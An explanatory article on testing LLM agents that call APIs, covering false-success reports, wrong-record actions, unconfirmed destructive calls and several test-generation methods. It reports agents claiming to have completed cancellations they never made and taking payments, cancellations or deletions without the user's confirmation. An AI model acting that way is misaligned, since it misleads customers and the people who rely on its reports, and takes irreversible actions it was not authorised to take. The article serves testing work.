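# Testing LLM agents that call APIs: generating conversations that trigger tool calls and checking what the calls changed

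## What has to be tested when an agent can act as well as reply?

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained to continue text. An LLM agent is a program that gives such a model instructions and a list of functions it may request, then executes the requests. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent runs a function, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats until the model produces a final answer. Engineers call these functions tools. Many tools reach other software through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program accepts from another.

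An agent in a shop's chat window can cancel an order as well as explain the cancellation policy. Anyone who knows the policy can spot a wrong explanation in the transcript, but a cancellation is recorded in a database, and the transcript may describe it wrongly or omit it. Testing such an agent therefore requires a conversation that leads it to act and a way to determine what its actions changed. The *agent under test* is the deployed model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards.

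### From a message to a changed record

A model produces text, and some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own".

Take a customer who writes to an online shop, "Please cancel the kettle I ordered on Tuesday." With the five steps of OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developer guide, a cancellation goes like this:

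1. The shop's software sends the message to the model, along with a list of tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model returns a tool call: the name `cancel_order` and the argument `order_id: 1042`.
3. The shop's software executes the call against the order system.
4. The software sends the result, perhaps `status: cancelled`, back to the model.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, or requests another call.

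A real cancellation usually takes several rounds because the agent has to look up the order number before using it. The customer sees only the messages.

Many developers connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools and sending calls to them. Its maintainers put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the MCP specification, a call that breaks a business rule returns an error that the model can read. If the kettle has already shipped, the agent should learn this from the error and tell the customer.

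A tester's options depend largely on who runs the interface the agent calls. The shop's order system is an *internal API*, run by the same organisation as the agent, so the shop can fill a copy with invented orders and inspect every record after a test. The refund may go through a payment company, whose interface is an *external API*. The shop cannot reset that company's records between tests and may not be able to see them.

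Tool calls also differ in whether they change anything. A *read action*, such as looking up an order, changes nothing, while a *write action*, such as cancelling one, does. A mistaken lookup wastes a little time, but a mistaken cancellation can leave the customer without the kettle they ordered. Any lasting change that a call makes outside the conversation is a *side effect*, whether or not anyone intended it.

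### Three failures behind the same polite reply

Suppose the customer has two open kettle orders, number 1042 for her own kitchen and number 1047 as a present. The shop requires the agent to name the order it is about to cancel and wait for a yes. The conversation ends with the agent writing, "I've cancelled Tuesday's kettle, and your refund is on its way." The agent could have written that after a correct cancellation or after at least three different failures.

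An agent may say it has completed a task, such as a cancellation, when the state of the system shows that it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success. The paper examines 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, retail and telecoms, with models from eight families. False success made up 44–52% of all failures in the domains where only the agent could operate the tools, but 3% in a domain where the simulated customer could check the state independently. These are shares of failed runs, so a shop can't use them to estimate how many of its customers would be misled. They do suggest that reading the agent's closing message is a poor way to find failures.

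An agent that can act may change the wrong record, for example by cancelling the wrong order. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, gave a small trained model calendar requests in which two events had the same title and differed only by date. The model deleted the wrong event in 12 of 29 cases. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated workplace, separates acting on the wrong record from reporting work as done when nothing was changed. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If the agent left an order open, the customer can ask again, but if it cancelled the wrong order, the customer may not find out until the item fails to arrive.

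The agent may also have cancelled the right kettle too early. Suppose it calls `cancel_order` on reading the first message, then asks "Shall I cancel order 1042?", receives a yes and writes that the job is done. The conversation looks correct, and the database holds exactly what the customer wanted. Only a record showing that the call came before the question reveals the failure. Kovalenko and Redchych counted 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks by Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. It asked before two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. Because the model is so small, this result is weak evidence about the rate among large commercial models.

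### The four parts of a test

A test of the cancellation needs a *starting state*, which is a database that holds two open, unshipped kettle orders and can be restored before every run. It needs a *conversation*, in which a person or program plays the customer, and the *agent under test*, with the same instructions and tools it will have when serving customers. It also needs a *check*, the rule, program or judge that decides whether the test passes. Software testers call the check an oracle.

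In the kettle example, a good check verifies that order 1042 is cancelled, that order 1047 is untouched, and that the customer agreed before the agent made the call. Verifying the last point requires a *trace*, a record of the run that includes tool calls as well as messages. Depending on the test, the check may compare records, inspect calls or use another language model to grade the run.

A test that can inspect the records can still give a misleading result if it checks for the wrong thing. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated airline customer who wanted to cancel a reservation that the rules did not allow her to cancel. The agent refused and offered a new booking instead, and the customer told it to go ahead. The conversation ended without any call to the booking tool, yet the benchmark gave the agent full marks. The benchmark's designers had allowed for a refusal, a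 forbidden cancellation or a forbidden change, but not for a refusal followed by a legitimate new booking, so the agent got full marks only because the conversation ended before it made the booking the customer had agreed to.

Ordinary API testing also has a starting state and a check, but testing an agent adds a conversation, which causes most of the extra difficulty. A tester of the order system can send the cancellation request for order 1042 directly and read the response, but a tester of the agent can only write messages that should lead the model to make that call. Her second message depends on the reply to her first. If the agent asks which kettle she means, a script that continues with "Yes, go ahead" no longer makes sense. If the run ends with no cancellation, the agent may be at fault, or the conversation may never have given it enough information to act.

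Testing is also harder because customers can ask for the same cancellation in many different ways, and the agent can confirm it in as many. Clerissi and Micucci (2026), in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, say the field's special challenges include activating the services behind the chat and then interpreting replies that nobody can predict word for word.

The agent also may not behave the same way twice. The same opening message may produce a question in one run and an immediate cancellation in the next. Testers call a test flaky when it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code (*Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, 2025). Clerissi and Micucci plan to run each of their tests five times to measure flakiness, even though they are studying chatbots with predefined conversation flows, which leave less room for variation than an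 LLM agent does.

### Sorting tools by what they change

The split between reads and writes is too coarse for the confirmation rule. Putting a kettle in a basket and paying for it are both writes, but few customers want to confirm the first. MCP lets tool developers attach hints about how a tool behaves. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers list hints for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed system. A tool without hints counts as risky on all four.

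Kovalenko and Redchych put similar information in a form a program can check. In EffectWorld, their simulated set of tools, each tool has one of four declared effects, and each effect implies a rule for the agent.

| Effect | What a call does | Examples from their online shop | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Estimate delivery | Skip it when the value is already known |
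| Read | Looks at records and changes nothing | Search products, get an order | Do not repeat it without a write in between |
| Write | Changes records in a way that someone can correct later | Add to cart, change delivery address | Read the record first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, and nobody can take it back | Place, cancel or refund an order | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

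Actions are classed by their consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. "Write" is narrower here than in the usual division between read and write actions, where cancelling an order is also a write.

Each tool also has a flag for whether its action is *idempotent*, meaning that executing it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as executing it once. Cancelling order 1042 is idempotent because the order is already cancelled when the second call runs. Adding a kettle to the cart is not, because a second call adds a second kettle. The flag is independent of the action's effect, so cancelling an order is still unsafe if the user didn't ask for it, even though it is safe to repeat.

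From these declarations Kovalenko and Redchych define an *effect-safe* trace. It meets three conditions:

- every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed;
- no write that lacks idempotence occurs twice;
- every write comes after a read of the state it changes.

Testing the last condition requires knowing which records a call touches, so each tool also declares a "footprint", a pattern such as `event:{event_id}` that the call's arguments fill in. The verifier then replays the recorded calls against the declarations, without human labels or a language model as judge.

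Checking effect safety catches the premature cancellation but can miss the other two kettle failures. An agent that makes no calls but reports success breaks none of the conditions. An agent that reads order 1047, proposes to cancel it and gets a yes from an inattentive user is also effect-safe. For a task to succeed, Kovalenko and Redchych therefore also require that the final state meets the goal, that the answer contains the necessary facts, and that there are no *collateral changes*, meaning changes outside the goal.

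The method depends on the declarations being complete and accurate. Kovalenko and Redchych could trust their labels because they also wrote the tools, but labels on other people's tools can't be trusted in the same way. Hints in MCP are optional, many servers omit them, and a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files.

Where the labels are sound, they can reveal problems that the overall success rate hides. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on office tasks, then tested it on shop tools it had never seen. One version of the training raised the success rate from 74% to 79%, but over the same 547 tasks, payments, cancellations and refunds made without a confirmed proposal rose from 7 to 37. The other version raised the success rate to 83% and these unconfirmed actions to 24.

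### History: from expected replies to expected calls

Before LLM agents, chatbot tests mostly compared text. Developers defined in advance the goals a user might have, called intents, and the conversational paths that served them. *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes Bottester, which IBM researchers proposed in 2017 to simulate the user's side of the chat. Botium, which became the most popular framework, pairs a list of ways to phrase each request with a list of acceptable replies. The test passes if the chatbot's reply matches an entry, and it can also check that the chatbot recognised the right intent. Clerissi and Micucci walk through a Botium test of a chatbot that books an appointment in Google Calendar. The test checks the sentence confirming the appointment, which only implies that the booking was made.

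Atefi and Alipour (2019), in *An Automated Testing Framework for Conversational Agents*, named specifying what the system should do and comparing utterances by meaning as open problems. Later researchers planted faults in chatbots to measure how many the tests would detect. In one such experiment, cited in *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, Botium's tests detected an average of 46% of the faults planted in chatbots built with Rasa.

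Once language models could request functions, researchers began to score the requests. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has 73 working APIs and 314 dialogues in which annotators wrote 753 correct calls. The researchers restored the databases to default values before each evaluation. They counted a call as correct if it performed the same query or modification as the annotated call and returned the same result. For the replies they kept an older measure, ROUGE-L, which scores how much a reply overlaps with a reference text.

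Farn and Shin (2023), in *ToolTalk*, treated mistakes with side effects as a separate matter. Their benchmark has 78 conversations and 28 simulated tools, each marked as an action or not. Let *G* be the calls in the reference conversation, *M* the calls that match them, *A* all the actions the agent took, and *I* the actions that executed without error but match nothing in the reference. Then

recall = |*M*| / |*G*|  and  incorrect action rate = |*I*| / |*A*|.

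A conversation succeeds only if recall is 1 and *I* is empty, so a single unwanted deletion fails it, but unnecessary lookups do not. On the 50 harder conversations, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 26% and GPT-4 in 50%. Both models are long out of date, but it is still instructive that GPT-4 completed more tasks with about the same incorrect action rate (25.1%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-3.5). Both sometimes called a tool with invented values before the user had supplied the necessary details, and in the worst cases they reported success without calling any tool.

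ToolTalk's conversations were fixed in advance. After each turn, Farn and Shin replaced the agent's calls and reply in the history with the reference versions before adding the next user message. An agent that cancelled the wrong kettle order in its second turn would begin its third with a history showing that it had cancelled the right one.

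## How are test conversations built from procedures, policies and API descriptions?

Writing test conversations by hand is slow, and a shop that changes its cancellation policy has to rewrite some of them. But the procedures its support staff follow, the policy in the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its APIs already imply what the conversations should contain. A language model can turn any of these documents into dialogues, but when it works directly from the text, it tends to repeat itself and invent orders or rules that do not exist. Researchers have therefore put something more structured between the document and the conversation, such as a graph, a model of the API's states or a database query.

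### From a support procedure to a graph

*Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida, 2024) describes an eight-step pipeline built at Zendesk, a customer-service software company. The pipeline uses GPT-4 for all the writing. It takes an intent (a short label for a customer's problem) and produces a set of tests that a program can score.

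The running example is the intent "order not received". The model first expands this intent into a procedure. The example procedure is a single sentence that lets a customer whose order has not arrived cancel it or get a refund if they give a correct order ID. The procedures that passed review in the real run were longer, averaging 315 words and 11 steps. The prompt forbids steps such as "explain the company's policy" and conditions that the procedure does not settle, because either would leave the correct reply undecided. A company that already has written procedures can skip this step and use those.

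In the second step, the model lists the APIs an agent would need, with their arguments and outputs. Here the agent needs only `get_order_details`, `cancel_order` and `refund_order`.

The third step produces a *flowgraph*, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is an agent action, either a message or an API call, and each arrow is a customer's reply or an API's output. In the example, the agent greets the customer, learns that the order is missing and asks for the order ID. The customer's answer leads to `get_order_details`, and two arrows leave that call. If the call finds the order, the agent offers a cancellation or a refund, and each choice leads to its own API call and closing message. If it finds nothing, the agent tells the customer, and a new order ID leads back to the lookup.

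In a flowgraph, the customer appears only in the labels on the arrows. The fourth step converts the flowgraph into a *conversation graph*, where customer messages are nodes too, so any route from the start to an end node is the outline of a dialogue. A program discards graphs of either kind that break structural rules. For example, a flowgraph must have exactly one starting node, and a customer message in a conversation graph must lead to an agent message or an API call.

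A graph contains only the steps written in the procedure. In the example, "I want to cancel the order" leads straight to `cancel_order`. If a shop's agent must first name the order and wait for the customer to confirm, the procedure must include that step, or the generated tests will count skipping it as correct.

Up to this point every customer cooperates. The fifth step adds noise. At each agent node, with a probability such as 20%, a program inserts a branch in which the customer goes off topic or tries to manipulate the agent. The agent is always expected to reply that it is only here to help with the original issue. These branches test whether the agent stays on task, but not how it handles a reasonable change of plan.

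### Spreading conversations over the graph

The sixth step picks routes through the graph. A plain random walk gives every possible next node the same chance, so by bad luck it can take one branch again and again and leave another untested. Arcadinho and colleagues instead count how often all the walks so far have visited each node. If *cᵢ* is the count for node *i*, its weight is *wᵢ* = *cᵢ* + 1, and the chance of moving to it is

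P(*i*) = (1/*wᵢ*) / Σⱼ (1/*wⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the nodes that could come next.

At the fork between cancelling and refunding, both branches start with a weight of 1, so each has a chance of 1/2. After one walk takes the cancellation branch, that branch's weight rises to 2 and its chance falls to 1/3. After two such walks, its chance is 1/4. The probability that *k* walks through this fork all take the cancellation branch is therefore 1/(*k* + 1)!, compared with 1/2ᵏ without the weights. For five walks, that is 1 in 720 instead of 1 in 32.

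The counts apply to single nodes, not whole routes. The sampler soon visits both the "order not found" branch and the refund branch, but it may never produce a conversation in which the customer gives a wrong ID, corrects it and then asks for a refund. An agent that sends the wrong ID to `refund_order` would fail only in that conversation.

### From a route to scored tests

In the seventh step the model writes out a conversation along each route, including the outputs of the APIs. In the eighth, a program cuts the conversation after every customer message and every API output. Everything before the cut becomes the context of a test, and the agent's next message or API call becomes the expected answer. A conversation that ends in a cancellation yields five tests:

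| Last item in the context | Expected next step |
|---|---|
| The customer reports that the order has not arrived | Ask for the order ID |
| The customer gives the ID 1042 | Call `get_order_details` with 1042 |
| API output: order found | Offer a cancellation or a refund |
| The customer chooses to cancel | Call `cancel_order` with 1042 |
| API output: success | Tell the customer that the order is cancelled |

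GPT-4 wrote the "success" in the last row. The test has no order system, and nothing executes the call that the agent requests. A program only compares the function's name and arguments with the expected ones. This catches an agent that is about to cancel order 1047 instead of 1042. It can't show whether the cancellation would have worked or what else it would have changed, and it leaves no records to inspect afterwards. The agent's earlier mistakes also don't carry over, because each test starts from the reference history, as each turn in ToolTalk does.

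### What survived, and what the scores mean

Arcadinho and colleagues began with 84 intents and had GPT-4 write two procedures for each. Two annotators reviewed the results along the way and removed anything either judged wrong. The final dataset, ALMITA, has 192 conversations and 1,420 tests, but these come from only 18 procedures and 14 of the original 84 intents. Complicated procedures probably produce faulty graphs more often than simple ones. If so, the filtering also made the dataset easier.

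To test whether the graphs helped, the same annotators reviewed 50 conversations that GPT-4 had written directly from procedures. They accepted 34 (68%), compared with 192 of the 217 written from graphs (88%). This comparison overstates the benefit of the graphs, because the annotators had already removed faulty flowgraphs by hand. Arcadinho and colleagues estimate that accounting for this would lower the acceptance rate for graph-based conversations to about 78%. With only 50 conversations written without graphs, the remaining ten-point gap could be due to chance. Coverage is a better argument for the graphs, because a model that writes directly from a procedure does not track which branches it has already used.

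A second version of the dataset, auto-ALMITA, had no human review. It kept 52 intents and 2,696 tests, and it ranked the models in the same order as ALMITA, with a correlation of 0.98 between the scores. A team that only wants to choose between models may therefore be able to do without annotators, although both datasets came from the same generator and the comparison involved only a handful of models. Rankings can stay the same even with a good number of bad tests, but a developer who investigates every failure will spend time on failures those tests cause.

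The scores are dated, since the models are from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o passed 88.9% of single tests but only 14.1% of whole conversations, where a conversation counts as correct only if every test in it passes. These two figures can't both be simple percentages of the same dataset. If 14.1% of 192 conversations were correct, 165 contained at least one failed test, but a pass rate of 88.9% on 1,420 tests leaves only about 158 failures. The component scores, about 70% for tests that require a reply and 89% for those that require an API call, imply a lower overall pass rate for single tests. Conversations still fail far more often than single tests, but the real gap is probably narrower than the headline figures suggest.

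Many of the failed replies may also have been acceptable. A reply passes if it scores at least 0.55 against the reference on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and Arcadinho and colleagues concede that some of their metrics may be too strict. The scores for API calls depend less on wording. When GPT-4o was right to make a call, it chose the correct function 99.8% of the time, but it then filled in the correct arguments only 92.2% of the time. For a shop, wrong arguments matter more than unexpected wording because they can cancel another customer's order.

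### Starting from the API

A company that tests its APIs has another source of material. An ordinary API test specifies a request and the response it should produce, for example a call that cancels order 1042 with the reason "late delivery". A language model can rewrite that request as something a customer might type, and the tester can check whether the agent recovers the original call. Every message then has an exact expected answer, and failures fall into groups according to where they arise:

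- **Choosing a tool.** The agent picks the wrong function, or repeats a call because the response gives it no idea what to do next.
- **Filling in the input.** The agent omits an argument, makes up one that the function does not have, or supplies the right argument with the wrong type or value.
- **Reading the output.** The agent can't parse the response, or the response is too long for the model.
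- **Execution.** The service rejects the agent's credentials or is down.

Each group of errors needs a different fix. When an agent passes a wrong argument, the tool's description is often unclear, and adding an example of a valid call may fix the problem. A call that fails because the service is down is not evidence about how well the agent works.

The wording of the message affects how hard the test is. "Cancel order_id 1042, reason late delivery" is almost a tool call. A real customer is more likely to write that the kettle still hasn't come and they no longer want it. A more natural message requires the agent to infer more, and the rewriting model is more likely to drop a detail the agent needs. A tester therefore has to compare each message with the original call before blaming the agent for a failure. The method also tests very little conversation, since a typical case is one message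 and one call.

*Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents StateGen, a tool that generates sequences of API calls. It produces a working program first, then a description of that program. Generating valid sequences is hard because most random ones are invalid. For example, a program can't change the delivery address on an order it has already cancelled. StateGen therefore keeps a model of the current state and considers only the calls that this state allows. Each call *o* is a function *o* : *S* × *P* → *S*, which takes a state and some parameters and returns a new state.

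From the valid calls, StateGen gives priority to one that forms a new pair with an earlier call. In a pair, one call creates or changes a piece of data and a later call uses it, even if other calls come between them. If no valid call forms a new pair, StateGen picks one with a probability proportional to 1/(ν + ε), where ν is the number of times its pair has already occurred and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The Zendesk sampler uses a similar method to spread its visits over the branches of a procedure rather than over the dependencies between calls.

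Each route through a finished program has five calls, and some programs contain an if-else branch. One copy of GPT-4.1 describes the program in ordinary language. A second copy reviews the description for ambiguity, unnatural phrasing and unnecessary detail, and the two exchange drafts and criticism for up to three rounds. Huang and colleagues run the original program and record its return value and the resulting state to use as the expected results for the check. For a service that stores user sessions, they compare all the stored items. For a set of ElevenLabs speech tools, they replace the remote service with a local substitute.

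Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to write programs directly from the API documentation. Those programs contained fewer distinct combinations of neighbouring calls, and many needed repairs to run correctly. StateGen avoids both problems, but someone has to model the states and transitions of each API by hand. They did this for five or six APIs in each of three scenarios.

The resulting benchmark, StateEval, has 120 coding tasks and no dialogues. The model under test receives the whole description at once, on average 717 tokens (words or parts of words), and writes a program. It can't ask which order the user means, and no user has to confirm anything. To test a conversational agent with these sequences, someone would have to split each description into several messages that a customer sends during the conversation.

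GPT-4.1, the best of the five models in the 2025 comparison, solved 56% of the tasks on the first attempt. With the speech tools, more than half of each model's failures were programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong result, such as a phone call in the wrong voice. A check that looked only for error messages would have passed these programs.

### Starting from the rules

Procedures mostly describe how to grant a request, but an agent also has to refuse some requests. In *EDGEGEN*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) at the software company SAP generate tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Whether a request breaks a rule usually depends on the records. The agent can grant "Please cancel my kettle" while the order is in the warehouse, but may have to refuse once the order has shipped. A test of the refusal therefore needs a shipped order in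 the database.

EDGEGEN takes the descriptions of the agent's tools, its policy document and a filled database. It then proceeds in six steps:

1. **Extract the rules.** A language model breaks the policy into statements that a tester can verify, such as a duty to check the customer's identity before changing a reservation. EDGEGEN keeps the five most important.
2. **Build a tool graph.** An arrow joins tool *tᵢ* to tool *tⱼ* if Out(*tᵢ*) ∩ In(*tⱼ*) ≠ ∅, meaning that the first returns a type of data that the second accepts. A tool that returns order IDs thus leads to `cancel_order`. A language model selects a workflow that also respects the order of steps in the policy. It may be a single call, a chain or a branching set of calls.
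3. **Enumerate the violations.** Five rules have 2⁵ = 32 subsets. The empty one gives an ordinary request, five give a single violation, ten give a pair, and so on. A language model removes subsets whose rules can't apply together.
4. **Find matching records.** A language model with read-only access queries the database in SQL, the standard query language, until it finds rows that make the scenario possible. If there are none, EDGEGEN tries another workflow and another set of violations.
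5. **Write the task.** The model writes a description of what the customer wants, which a simulated user will act out, and a list of assertions about what the agent should do.
6. **Verify it.** SQL queries confirm that the identifiers and facts in the task match the database. A further check asks whether the agent could give the expected response with the tools and data it has. If the expected response is a refusal, the records must contain the reason for it. EDGEGEN discards a task that fails and starts again.

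In one airline task, a customer called Olivia Parker wants to cancel a return flight and asks whether the airline owes her compensation. She made her uninsured economy reservation more than 24 hours ago, and the airline has not cancelled any of her flights. The agent should turn down both requests and explain why. In another task, the customer says that a flight has already left or been badly disrupted, while the database lists it as available. The agent should look up the status before accepting the claim. The verification step has to allow this kind of false claim but reject reservation numbers that the language model has made up.

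Tasks generated without such verification can contain invented details. Abichandani and colleagues adapted two earlier generators to the same benchmarks and found tasks with reservations that did not exist and airports that the simulated airline did not serve. One retail task had a street address in place of the order number. Avoiding these errors takes longer. EDGEGEN needed 144 seconds for an airline task, while the alternatives needed at most 11 seconds.

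The generated tasks also cover situations that human-written ones can miss. Abichandani and colleagues compared ten EDGEGEN tasks with ten human-written tasks from the airline part of τ²-bench. Four of the generated tasks required the agent to refuse compensation, and three required it to check a customer's claim against the records. None of the human-written tasks required either, and half involved changes to several details of a booking. Ten tasks are too few to characterise the whole benchmark, but the difference is what one would expect if people find it easier to imagine requests that succeed.

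#### Where the verified tasks still go wrong

EDGEGEN enumerates combinations of rules thoroughly, but its scenarios combine only five of the 32 rules that Abichandani and colleagues counted by hand in the airline policy. Some cut is unavoidable, because 32 rules have more than four billion subsets, but it leaves most of the rules without a test that targets them.

Across three benchmarks, the extraction found 92% of the 63 rules that people had identified, but about 5% of the rules it produced were incorrect. One incorrect rule was that baggage must not exceed the free allowance, although the policy lets customers buy extra bags for $50 each. SQL verification can't catch this mistake because the customer and the reservation both exist, so the test could fail an agent that correctly sells an extra bag.

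The assertions may also fail to check the rule that a task is meant to test. In one published example, the targeted rules require the agent to give the customer a booking reference and to list the baggage allowance. The task's two assertions concern airport codes and the search for a connecting flight, so an agent could break both rules and still pass.

An LLM judge decides whether the agent has met each assertion, and a human study gives some idea of how often the verdicts are wrong. Abichandani and colleagues examined ten airline runs that had received full marks and found that only six were correct. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, only four of ten such runs were correct. The rest had loose assertions, missing details in the task or errors by the judge. Failing verdicts were more reliable, with the agent at fault in 10 of 15 failed airline runs and 9 of 12 failed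 ToolSandbox runs. The samples are tiny, but they suggest EDGEGEN is better at setting up a situation than at checking how the agent handled it.

Most of the reported results concern training. Abichandani and colleagues generated 15 tasks for each of three benchmarks, had GPT-5.4 attempt every task eight times, and trained six open models on the successful runs. Average progress towards completing a task, scored from 0 to 1, rose for all six models on all three benchmarks. In the airline domain, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-3B, had the largest relative gain, from 0.26 to 0.37, while the largest model barely improved. With only 10 to 15 test tasks per benchmark, the small gains are weak evidence of improvement.

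They also used the tasks to rewrite an agent's instructions and tool descriptions without training the model. This raised the score of Gemma-4-e4b, a small model, from 0.43 to 0.56, while human-written tasks raised it to 0.51. For GPT-5.4, human-written tasks worked slightly better (0.83 against 0.80). An improved score shows that the tasks contain something useful, but not that each test's verdict is correct, because an agent can learn from a set of tests in which many verdicts are wrong.

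### Rules that occur together, and the agent's own code

EDGEGEN treats every feasible combination of its five rules as worth testing, however unlikely it is in practice. IntellAgent, a framework from 2025, represents the agent's policy as a weighted graph. Each node is a rule with a difficulty score, and each edge's weight estimates how likely its two rules are to matter in the same conversation. A random walk collects rules until their combined difficulty reaches a target, and a language model then invents a customer request and database contents to match. For a shop's agent, this would produce more tests that combine a late delivery with a refund than tests that combine a late delivery with a lost password. IntellAgent can create the records that a scenario needs, while EDGEGEN has to find them in an existing database.

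A policy document describes what an agent should do, but the agent's code may do something else. The Agent-Testing Agent, presented in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, starts by analysing the code of the agent being tested, and also questions its developer and searches published research. An LLM judge scores each test conversation, and the system uses these scores to focus later tests on the agent's weakest abilities. This is a sensible way to find failures quickly, but the resulting failure rate can't be used as an estimate for ordinary customers because the method seeks out the worst cases.

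### Choosing between the methods

The methods with the most detailed published accounts of their filtering differ in what a team must already have:

| Method | What it needs | What it covers systematically | How it removes invalid tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMITA pipeline (Arcadinho and colleagues) | An intent; optionally real procedures and APIs | Branches of a procedure | Programs check the graphs, and two annotators review the output |
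| StateGen (Huang and colleagues) | A hand-built model of the API's states | Pairs of calls that share data | Only valid calls enter a program; a second model and three people review the descriptions |
| EDGEGEN (Abichandani and colleagues) | A policy document, tool descriptions and a filled database | Combinations of up to five rules | A model removes impossible combinations, and SQL queries check the facts |

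A company with good written procedures can use the first method to generate a test for each branch with little preparation. If it mainly worries that its agent will grant forbidden refunds, it needs something like EDGEGEN and a database with both orders that satisfy each rule and orders that break it. StateGen suits an agent that must chain many calls, if someone has time to model the API.

None of the automatic filters removed the need for human review. ALMITA's annotators rejected 25 of 217 conversations after the earlier filtering, and StateEval's three reviewers rejected 27 of 180 tasks that a second model had already checked. EDGEGEN has no human review, and faulty tasks or data accounted for 5 of the 15 failed airline runs in the human study. A team that uses generated tests should therefore read the failed runs before changing the agent. It should also read a sample of the passing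 runs, because a loose assertion can pass a run that should have failed.

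## How can tests be generated when only the chat is visible?

A tester may not have the agent's procedures, policies or API descriptions, which belong to whoever built it. For example, a shop that rents its support agent from a vendor sees only the chat window that its customers see. Even a team that has all these documents may want tests that do not rely on them, because a new model or a reworded instruction can change how the agent behaves while the documents stay the same. Testing through the chat alone is a form of *black-box testing*. The tester sends messages and reads replies but cannot see the agent's instructions, its tool calls or the records those calls act on.

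Many serious failures occur at a *workflow boundary*, a point where the agent must confirm, verify or refuse before it proceeds. One example is the shop's rule that the agent must name the kettle order and wait for a yes. A black-box tester does not know where an agent's boundaries are and cannot reach most of them with a single message. The shop's agent, for instance, asks for confirmation only after it has found the order.

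*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval, a tool that tackles both problems. It has two operations: `reset` starts a new session, and `invoke` sends one customer message and returns the agent's reply. AgentEval builds a map of the agent's behaviour from the resulting conversations, then uses the map to write tests.

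### Exploring the agent

AgentEval starts with 12 exploratory conversations of at most six turns, each in a new session. A language model plans each conversation and plays the customer. The first four follow a fixed schedule: in one, the model asks what the agent can do and what information it needs; in two, it carries an ordinary request through to the end; and in one, it repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent handles it the same way. Before each of the other eight, the model reads the conversations so far and picks a behaviour they have hardly covered.

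In one exploratory conversation with an airline's agent, the customer cancels a reservation:

| Customer's message | Agent's reply | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her user ID, asks for her reservations and wants to cancel one | Lists three bookings and asks which one, and why | List reservations |
| Names booking Z7GOZK and says her plans have changed | Says the booking is eligible and asks whether to go ahead | Request confirmation |
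| Says yes | Reports that it has cancelled the booking | Confirm completion |

The last column holds *activities*, short labels for what the agent is doing in each reply. A language model reads all the conversations and writes one list of labels, so that "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same label. It also labels what the customer did in each turn, such as naming a booking or saying yes.

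### From conversations to a graph

A short program turns the labelled conversations into a *directly-follows graph*. The technique comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs how an organisation works from the logs of its software. The graph is 𝒢 = (*V*, *E*, *S*, *T*), where

- *V* is the set of activities;
- *E* contains the pair (*v*, *v′*) if *v′* came immediately after *v* in at least one conversation;
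- *S* and *T* are the activities that opened and closed conversations.

The program also counts how often each activity and each pair occurred, and stores the customer's action with the pair.

The airline conversation gives three nodes joined by two arrows, and the arrow from "request confirmation" to "confirm completion" carries the action "yes". In a second conversation, the customer asks to cancel an ineligible booking, and the agent refuses and explains the policy. If that conversation opens the same way, it adds one node, "deny and explain policy", and one arrow to it from "list reservations". The graph now forks depending on which booking the customer names, and every route to a completed cancellation passes through a request for confirmation. One full graph of the airline agent had 46 activities and 54 transitions.

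This graph records what the agent did, right or wrong, whereas Arcadinho and colleagues derive their flowgraphs from written procedures. If the agent never asks for confirmation, the graph has no confirmation node. Joining conversations can also create routes that were never observed. If one conversation goes from activity A to B and another from B to C, the graph contains the route A–B–C, even if the agent would never follow it.

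### Replaying a route and changing one step

AgentEval writes up to 50 *functional tests* directly from the conversations, without the graph. Each one replays a workflow the agent has already completed, using the same user IDs and booking codes, since the tester knows those exist. The pass criteria come from the original outcome and include any prices or statuses the agent stated. If an updated agent quotes a different price, the test fails. This helps catch unintended changes between versions, but if the agent quoted a wrong price during exploration, the test will treat that price as correct.

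AgentEval uses the graph to generate the *boundary tests*. It takes a few nodes at a time and asks a language model for tests that disturb the workflow near each one, until it has 50 tests. In the airline example, the customer might say yes before the agent has asked for confirmation, or insist on cancelling a booking the agent has just refused to cancel. If the boundary lies several turns into the conversation, the test first repeats the customer messages that led there and then changes one of them. In a simpler test, the customer gives her user ID and asks for the details of "my reservation" without saying which. The agent passes if it asks which one she means or offers to look up her bookings, and fails if it reveals the details of a reservation.

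During a test, a language model plays the customer and adapts its wording to the agent's replies. A separate LLM judge then reads the messages and returns pass, fail or inconclusive. Inconclusive means the run ended before it reached the boundary.

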